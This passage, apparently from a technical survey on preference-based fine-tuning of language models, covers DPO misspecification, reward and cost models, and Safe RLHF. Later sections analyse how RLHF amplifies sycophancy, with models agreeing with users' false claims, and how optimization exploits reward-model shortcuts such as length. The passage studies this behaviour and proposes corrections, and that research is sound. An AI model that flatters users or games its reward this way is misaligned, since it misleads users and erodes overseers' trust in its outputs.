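Engineers typically use much smaller values of β. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) set β to 0.1 in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* and describe this as DPO's default. In the example with only good and poor compared, that value gives θ = 10, and the model almost always gives the good response. The expected reward is then barely below 2, so training does little harm relative to the starting model. But two-stage training with the true rewards would reach almost 3. In this example, a weaker penalty therefore reduces the harm relative to the starting model but widens the gap to the best achievable result.

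### One parameter against eight billion

A single parameter for three responses is an extreme case. Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion parameters, whereas the UltraFeedback data contain roughly 340,000 comparisons, or 680,000 responses. Within the linear approximation, if the gradients of those responses are linearly independent, some change in the parameters can give them any set of implicit rewards. The network can then fit the comparisons it trains on, although it is still misspecified over all possible texts.

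Linearly independent gradients also create a difficulty for AuxDPO. The average of δ(y) × gⱼ(y) over the training responses can then be zero for every parameter only if every δ is zero, which turns AuxDPO back into DPO. For large models, the implementation therefore replaces this requirement with a penalty on each batch and adds a small term that rewards nonzero δ. Gopalan and colleagues say that this avoids the trivial solution. But the version they tested on large models is then not quite the one their theorem covers, and some of its advantage may have another source.

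The theory fits better when engineers train only a small part of a network, often to save memory. Gopalan and colleagues also varied the share of trainable layers from 25% to 100%, and tried training only the last layer or small adapters within it. They report that AuxDPO significantly outperformed DPO in the two smallest settings, as the theory predicts. However, its advantage was also larger when the test data differed from the training data, which limited capacity alone doesn't explain.

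### Whether two-stage training has the right reward

The comparison in the example favors two-stage training because it assumes a correct reward model. If people never judge the best response, no reward model can learn its value from their comparisons. The ten-to-one mix is a fairer case, because unlimited data on every pair would let a flexible reward model learn all three rewards.

A reward model can also be too limited. If it can represent only rewards proportional to 1, −1 and 0, it learns the same wrong reward as DPO from the same data, and the second stage then produces the same policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves this in general and works out the other cases for unlimited data.

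| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Network can produce the best policy | Both methods find it | DPO is at least as good |
| Network cannot | Two-stage training is at least as good | Either can win, but they tie if they can represent the same rewards |

Online DPO collects new comparisons of the model's current responses. In the lower-left case, this doesn't reliably close the gap. If both methods share the same limits, however, online DPO can outperform both, because its comparisons cover the responses the model now gives.

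Which case is typical depends on whether rewards are easier to represent than policies. Shi and colleagues argue that rewards are easier. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so at every token the best policy has to reflect how good the possible continuations are and how likely the starting model is to write them. A reward model only has to score the finished text. This may explain why a small reward model is often good enough. For example, OpenAI's InstructGPT project used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter language model.

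The same difference affects how much data each method needs. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses, in which the reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. The best policy generally depends on all d. With n comparisons, the squared error in the learned reward is of order k log(d)/n for a reward model that exploits the sparsity, and at least of order d/n for DPO. For d = 1,000, k = 10 and a million comparisons, these errors are 0.00007 and 0.001, up to constants. But the smaller error requires an estimator that directly limits the number of nonzero weights, which is generally slow to compute. Their faster estimator is only guaranteed an error of order √(k log(d)/n), or about 0.008, which is larger than the 0.001 for DPO.

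Shi and colleagues tested the predictions on GPT-2 Large, using another model's harmlessness scores as the true reward. With half of the language model's layers frozen and a perfect reward model, two-stage training outperformed online DPO. Online DPO did better when the language model was fully trainable and the reward model was restricted. Each result comes from three runs of a model with 774 million parameters, so it supports the predicted direction of the effect but doesn't establish its size in current systems. They also cite larger studies with the same pattern.

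### Ratings and other repairs

Viano and colleagues add a rating gap to DPO's preference data, a measure of how much better the preferred response is. Their main algorithm, RDPO, subtracts (β/β₁) times this gap from the difference in implicit rewards before applying the Bradley-Terry formula, so a smaller β₁ gives the ratings more weight. They fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured how often the models' answers beat GPT-4's on two benchmarks. RDPO ranked first in three of the six tests and second or third in the others. With a suitable β₁, it also kept most of its advantage when the researchers corrupted some of the ratings.

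However, these results don't refute the misspecification argument, because the theory assumes that the network can produce the best policy for any bounded reward. In the three-response example, accurate ratings would even do harm, because they make the learner respond more strongly to a comparison that its single parameter can't represent properly. Suppose people compare only the good and poor responses, the rating gap is correctly 1, and β₁ = β, as in the experiments of Viano and colleagues. RDPO then sets βθ to 2 instead of 1, and with β = 10 the expected reward falls to 1.940 instead of 1.968.

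*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) finds that DPO can also depart from two-stage training because of how strongly the starting model already favours one response over the other. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the difference in log-probability between preferred and rejected responses had a standard deviation of 46.7, while the correction required by the reward averaged 0.2. By the paper's analysis, DPO optimizes a different objective from RLHF on nearly half of the pairs. The measurement covers one model and one dataset, and log-probabilities of whole responses vary greatly with length, so the proportion could differ elsewhere.

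The choice of pairs can matter even when the policy is unrestricted. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) studies preferences that need not fit the Bradley-Terry model and proves that DPO still has a unique solution for each way of sampling pairs, though there is generally no formula for it. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this second kind of misspecification with an estimate of people's preferences that converges to the truth if either the preference model or the model of how the responses arose is correct. Meeting either condition does not let the trained network represent more policies.

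Small differences between DPO variants also call for caution. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared many of them on school mathematics problems, with five runs of each on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. DPO solved 49.8% of the problems, IPO 52.4% and DPOP 53.6%, but neither improvement was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the tests by Gopalan and colleagues, the 8B model trained on UltraFeedback answered 31.7% of the exam questions correctly with IPO, 32.6% with DPOP and 39.3% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO's lead is larger than the differences in the mathematics study, which did not test it.

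## Reward and cost models in large language systems

As with DPO, nobody writes a feature list for a separate reward model. Developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single score. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write this score as a weighted sum w·φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a list of numbers the network computes from the prompt x and the response y. The list has 768 entries for the smallest GPT-2 model, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. Training usually adjusts the whole network, so the features change along with w.

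This suggests an argument that large networks escape the problem of missing features:

- A large network can represent almost any function of its inputs.
- Training finds the features that matter to people.
- The inputs contain what people care about.
- A single score can express it.

If all of this were true, developers would only need enough comparisons. The claim about representation is well supported, but the others are weaker.

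### What a network can represent

Dong and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a network of finite size can tell apart any two responses that differ by more than a chosen amount. They also bound the error from merging similar responses. If responses with the same representation never differ by more than 0.2 in any rater's utility, the root mean square error in the predicted preferences is at most 10 percentage points.

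The proof shows that a suitable network exists, not that training finds it. It also covers only differences that appear in the text.

### What training finds

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. They had each model score single words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based ones to words about relationships, such as "love".

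To rule out differences in the preference data, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same comparisons with the same settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed, then levelled off about a third of the way through training. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Models built on Qwen still differed from the others after 100,000, and an existing pair of Llama and Gemma models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000. That pair's developers used a method that preserves the original model's language abilities, and the method may have preserved its biases too.

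This looks more like ambiguity than misspecification. The comparisons don't settle some questions, so pretraining determines the answers. More comparisons on those questions might therefore help, but a larger network might not, since the corresponding difference between the underlying language models generally grew with size, up to 70 billion parameters. The evidence comes mostly from one-word answers, so we can infer less from it about how reward models judge whole responses.

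Reward models also respond to surface properties such as length. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports a reward model that ranked 87.6% of easy test pairs correctly but only 42.0% of hard ones, worse than guessing. The model had evidently used length as a substitute for quality, which worked only on the easy pairs. Correcting for length alone reversed the pattern, with 46.3% accuracy on easy pairs and 72.0% on hard ones. The paper's own correction had a milder effect, with 74.0% on easy pairs and 54.3% on hard ones. On a separate benchmark, accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.5% with the paper's correction and to 64.6% with the length correction, though the length result comes from a single run.

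Some of these shortcuts come from the data. *UNMASK* (2026) searched for surface patterns that separate preferred responses from rejected ones. In a set of mathematics comparisons, responses containing the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" had 22.7 times the odds of being preferred. In a set about following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns was significant. *UNMASK* notes that this set may contain no surface signal, or only one that the candidate patterns cannot express. A search for shortcuts can therefore also be limited by an incomplete feature list.

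*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) finds links between length, sycophancy and confident wording, so correcting a reward model's bias towards one can redirect optimization towards the others. It adds that length is partly a legitimate signal, because longer responses can contain more information. The direction of length bias also varies. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), ordinary reward models gave longer mathematical answers lower scores. A model that separated relevant from irrelevant parts of its representation gave nearly the same average score at every length.

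### Facts that are not in the text

Whether a response is acceptable can depend on who reads it. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected advice on health and finance from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals wrote profiles of people with low, medium and high vulnerability, with 14 facts about each person. Another language model, o3, then rated the safety of each response from 1 to 7, once without a profile and once with one.

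| User's vulnerability | Rating without the profile | Rating with the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Low | about 5 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium, finance | about 5 | about 5 |
| Medium, health | about 5 | about 4 |
| High | about 5 | about 3 |

If the same response deserves a 5 for one user and a 3 for another, any score computed from the text alone is wrong by at least 1 for at least one of them. This is the same problem as with rides A and B, and a larger network can't solve it.

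Users can describe their situation in the prompt. Kempermann and colleagues tested this by adding one, three or five facts to each prompt, choosing either those that professionals considered most important for safety or those that users said they would be most likely to mention. Neither choice fully closed the gap. The researchers did not validate o3 against human experts, so the exact ratings deserve little weight, but the direction was the same for all three models and both subjects. A system could also keep facts from earlier conversations, but a reward model could learn from them only if both the raters and the model saw them.

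Preference data can also omit the raters' working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful conditions may change what raters prefer. Suppose that rested raters prefer a careful answer to a soothing one 70% of the time, that strained raters do so 40% of the time, and that strained raters supply 30% of the labels. As the developer collects more labels, the share favouring the careful answer converges to 61% rather than the rested raters' 70%. Using independent raters doesn't solve this if strain affects their judgements in the same direction. The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no measurements, and most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation rather than preference ranking.

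*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that a label can reflect a settled preference, a weak one that depends on how the question is asked, or no preference at all. A developer who sees only the label cannot tell which.

### One score for many people

Raters also disagree for reasons other than carelessness. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, as evidence that preferences depend on the person and the context. A standard reward model pools these judgements into one score.

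According to *AllotNet* (2026), Siththaranjan and colleagues found in 2023 that when preferences depend on context the model doesn't observe, Bradley-Terry learning ranks options by Borda count, which is in effect the average share of comparisons each option wins. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If raters compare only A and B, A wins with 60%. If they compare all three pairs equally often, the average win rates are 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C. B now gets the highest score, although no rater's preference between A and B has changed.

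Counting wins also ignores how strongly each answer affects people. Suppose 80% of users slightly prefer a blunt answer and the other 20% find it seriously harmful. If everyone reliably chooses the answer they prefer, the blunt one wins 80% of comparisons and gets the higher score. This is especially bad for constraints, which often exist to protect a minority.

A better representation of the responses does not remove the disagreement. In the earlier example of circular preferences among A, B and C, a model that can distinguish all three responses still predicts 50% for every pair at its best fit. Dong and colleagues attribute the whole loss to disagreement. If the model cannot distinguish A from C, its predictions and loss are the same, but the loss now counts as missing information.

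In experiments with joke ratings and sushi rankings, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. A richer representation, like a longer feature list, cannot make the best possible fit worse, so the loss probably rises at high dimensions because of limited data or the fitting procedure. The experiments show that disagreement accounts for a growing part of the loss as the representation improves.

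In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), reward models trained on a mix of opposite preferences tended to learn spurious cues such as text format. Recording which preference each comparison expressed helped prevent this.

Another remedy is to learn several scores. *MiCRo* (2025) models the population as a mixture of groups, each with its own Bradley-Terry reward, and weights the groups according to the prompt. *AllotNet* similarly combines several sets of weights according to recorded facts about the situation. These methods can represent disagreement that a single score would average away. But if the input doesn't show which group a user belongs to, the system still has to guess which group's score to apply.

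### Separate models for harm

Harm is the case where a separate score seems most natural. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses two sets of labels. As *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) explains, raters say which response is more helpful and, separately, which is more harmful. The first set trains a reward model r and the second a cost model c. The language model then learns to

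maximize the average of r(x, y) − λ × (KL divergence from the starting model), subject to the average of c(x, y) ≤ τ

where τ is the limit. Raters no longer have to decide how much helpfulness is worth how much harm. Developers can also tighten the limit without collecting new labels.

The limit applies to an average, which can hide rare but severe harm. If 99 responses have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, so the system meets a limit of 0. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) replaces the average constraint with a guarantee that holds with high probability. The paper tested the method on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. It measured harm with the same kind of learned cost model used in training, so the results don't cover harm that the cost model misses. Other follow-ups constrain the whole distribution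 of costs, or apply the trade-off while the model generates text, without changing its weights.

Comparisons are also an awkward basis for a cost model. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that when both responses are harmless, the Bradley-Terry loss still pushes one of them towards a higher cost. It gives two examples of safe responses that Safe RLHF's cost model scored as unsafe, at 0.80 and 0.70, while its own classifier gave them 0.05 and 0.35. The paper selected these examples, and a response can have a higher cost than another without exceeding the limit. Separate labels of safe and unsafe can set that limit, as in the method of Li and colleagues.

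One fix for cost models that underestimate disasters is to require unsafe behaviour to score above a value δ instead of just above 0. When unsafe behaviour has a learned cost of 1, the usual loss pushes that cost up with a strength of 0.27, and setting δ = 2 raises the strength to 0.73. But safe and unsafe labels don't show how bad the worst cases are, so a developer can't use them to work out which δ gives the right average cost.

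### Safety from mixed preferences

Separate reward and cost labels are not always available. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* assumes that users want different things but all object to the same unsafe behaviour. If this shared objection outweighs any difference in taste, everyone prefers every safe behaviour to every unsafe one. With unlimited data, a single reward model then learns this ranking.

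The same model also learns the preferences of the largest group. Suppose there are ten possible behaviours, and one group ranks at least two other behaviours between any two that users disagree about. By the paper's theorem, if that group supplies more than 75% of the data, the learned ranking matches the group's ranking exactly. Adding this reward to a new task can then pull the system towards the majority's old goals.

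The proposed method therefore combines behaviours instead of rewards. It infers a hidden user type from each person's comparisons and learns a safe way of behaving for each type. For a new task, a controller repeatedly chooses among these behaviours to maximize task reward. The next table gives averages over six simulated environments. A task reward of 1 equals the reward of a method that knows the true safety rule, and a safety cost of 1 equals the cost of a method that ignores safety.

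| Method | Preferences it learns from | Task reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | none | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward plus one learned reward, equal weights | mixed | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Task reward plus a separate safety reward | safety only | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| Combined behaviours, version 1 | mixed | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Combined behaviours, version 2 | mixed | 0.92 | 0.02 |

Separate safety labels gave the best balance, so they are worth collecting where possible. Combining behaviours recovered most of the benefit without these labels. When one group supplied ten times as much data as the others, combining behaviours lost less than 0.02 in average performance, while methods that add rewards lost at least 0.1.

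A small language test with one question and three categories of answer, each with safe and harmful versions, gave a similar result. The method reduced the safety cost from 0.24 to 0, but the task reward also fell, from 0.95 to 0.75. All the preferences were simulated, and randomly flipping some of them made the behaviour less safe. Real users may also disagree about what counts as unsafe.

None of these designs can supply a missing feature. A cost model gets the same prompt and response as the reward model. If a piece of financial advice is safe for one user and dangerous for another, and nothing in the text distinguishes them, the cost model must give both cases the same score. Separate labels help when the text contains the relevant facts but a response's helpfulness would otherwise distract raters from them. If raters know facts that aren't in the text, their labels can reflect those facts,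 but the model can only learn the average label for each text.

### How human feedback increases sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how optimization can turn a small bias in a reward model into a larger change in behaviour. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies something false, and divide the responses into those that agree and those that correct the user. Let p be the share of agreeing responses before training. Let M₁ be the average of exp(r/λ) over agreeing responses, M₀ the same average over correcting ones, and Z the average over all responses. Under ideal training with a Kullback-Leibler penalty of strength λ, the share of agreeing responses changes by exactly

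p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀) / Z

Agreement therefore increases if and only if M₁ is larger than M₀. Suppose agreeing always earns a reward of 1, correcting earns 0, and λ = 1. A model that agreed 30% of the time will then agree 54% of the time. A model that agreed only 1% of the time will agree 2.7% of the time, so a model that reliably corrects users is partly protected.

When optimization is weak, only the average rewards matter, but when it is strong, a few very high rewards can dominate. Suppose correcting always earns a reward of 0.5, while agreeing earns 0 in 90% of cases and 3 in the other 10%. Correcting has the higher average reward, so if the model initially agrees with probability p = 30%, weak optimization (λ = 10) lowers agreement slightly, to 29.7%. Stronger optimization (λ = 1) raises it to 43%. Best-of-n sampling behaves similarly, since a larger n gives more weight to the highest-scoring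 responses.

The bias can come from the raters. Let B be the log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one, averaged over all such pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model is well specified, agreeing responses have a higher average reward exactly when B is positive. B can be negative even if raters favour agreement in most pairs. For example, if they prefer agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but prefer the correction 99% of the time in the tenth, B is slightly negative.

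When the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, Shapira and colleagues can still guarantee that the average reward for agreeing exceeds that for correcting by at least

B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

Here ε is the average error in the predicted preference probabilities, and all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With an average error of 2 percentage points, the subtracted term is 0.22 when δ = 0.1 and 2.0 when δ = 0.01. The same average error therefore makes the reward much less predictable when preferences can be nearly unanimous.

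Researchers measured how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Under best-of-n sampling, sycophancy increased with n on these prompts and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts. A model fully trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic than its predecessor.

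This is good evidence that a biased reward can lead to biased behaviour. The experiments don't trace the reward back to particular raters, though the paper cites earlier work in which people tended to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) found a case where training did not amplify sycophancy. Its two reward models gave about the same score to responses that followed a user's wrong suggestion and responses that didn't, although a more trusted reward scored those that followed it 0.40 to 1.43 lower. Yet reinforcement learning changed the rate at which models followed the suggestion by at most nine percentage points. This fits the theory of Shapira and colleagues, at least for weak optimization. A reward model whose scores don't depend on correctness fails to reduce sycophancy, but it also creates little pressure to increase it.

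The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of every response that agrees with a false claim. If M₁ is larger than M₀, the smallest penalty that prevents an increase in agreement is λ log(M₁/M₀). This is 1 in the first example and 0.57 in the second, where λ = 1. In both cases agreement returns to 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the ways to prevent an increase, this one stays closest to the result of ordinary training.

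They did not test the correction, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. The correction requires a detector that recognizes false claims and agreement with them, and strong optimization may exploit the detector's mistakes. In effect, the developer is adding a feature by hand, which works for sycophancy because researchers already know what to look for.

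### What the bounds mean for learned features

The theory behind ε√d assumes a fixed list of features, and it isn't obvious what d should be in a network. The simplest choice is the number of inputs to the final layer. For LLaMA 7B, d = 4,096, so the bound ε(1 + √(2d)) is about 92 times ε. Even if some weighted sum of these inputs came within 0.01 of the true reward for every response, the bound would only limit the error to 0.92, which is almost no guarantee for rewards between 0 and 1.

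If developers freeze the network and train only the final layer, this d is the right quantity, but the bound still assumes direct answers about well-chosen responses, whereas reward models learn from comparisons of whatever responses were available. If developers train the whole network, the features change during training and the theorem no longer applies. Counting all the parameters, as in the linear approximation to DPO, would give a d in the billions. If responses vary along only 50 directions in the final layer, however, d is effectively 50 and the factor is 11. Training also makes the features informative, whereas the worst cases, which take billions of queries, depend mainly on uninformative features.

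The bound of Cε² on the squared error in use transfers more easily because it doesn't depend on features. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a matching kind of limit for systems that choose among a language model's responses. They define ε² as the mean squared error of the reward model on those responses, and C as an average density ratio instead of the largest one. For any method of choosing, there is a case in which it falls short of a better policy by at least

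¼ × √(C × ε²)

provided C is at least 16 and the language model allows a ratio that high. With ε = 0.1 and C = 100, the loss is 0.25.

The damage also appeared on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As n increased in best-of-n sampling, accuracy first rose and then fell, while the learned reward stayed high. The proposed alternative penalizes responses that would become much more common than they were in the original model, and its accuracy did not fall as n grew. The experiment shows that optimization can amplify reward errors in a real language model, but it doesn't show that the loss follows the worst-case formula.

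| Quantity | Possible meaning for a reward model | What researchers can measure |
|---|---|---|
| d | Length of the final feature list, number of directions in which responses vary, or number of parameters | The list length and parameter count are known, and the number of directions can be estimated |
| Largest error ε | Largest error over all possible texts, for the best setting of the network | Not measurable, because nobody knows the true reward of every text |
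| Average error ε | Root mean square error on sampled responses | Measurable where answers can be checked, as in mathematics, or against a trusted reward model |
| C | How much more common a response becomes in use | At most n for best-of-n sampling, and computable for individual responses from the models' probabilities |

Nobody appears to have measured d, ε and C together for a deployed reward model. Liu and colleagues list robustness and distribution shift among the statistical problems that learned rewards raise, and name robustness and uncertainty as topics for future research.

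As with the unrecorded cyclists, measuring C from text alone would miss a change in the users. Suppose raters judged a chatbot's financial advice with financially secure customers in mind, and a company later offers the same chatbot to people in debt. The prompts and responses may look the same as before, in which case the measured C would be 1.
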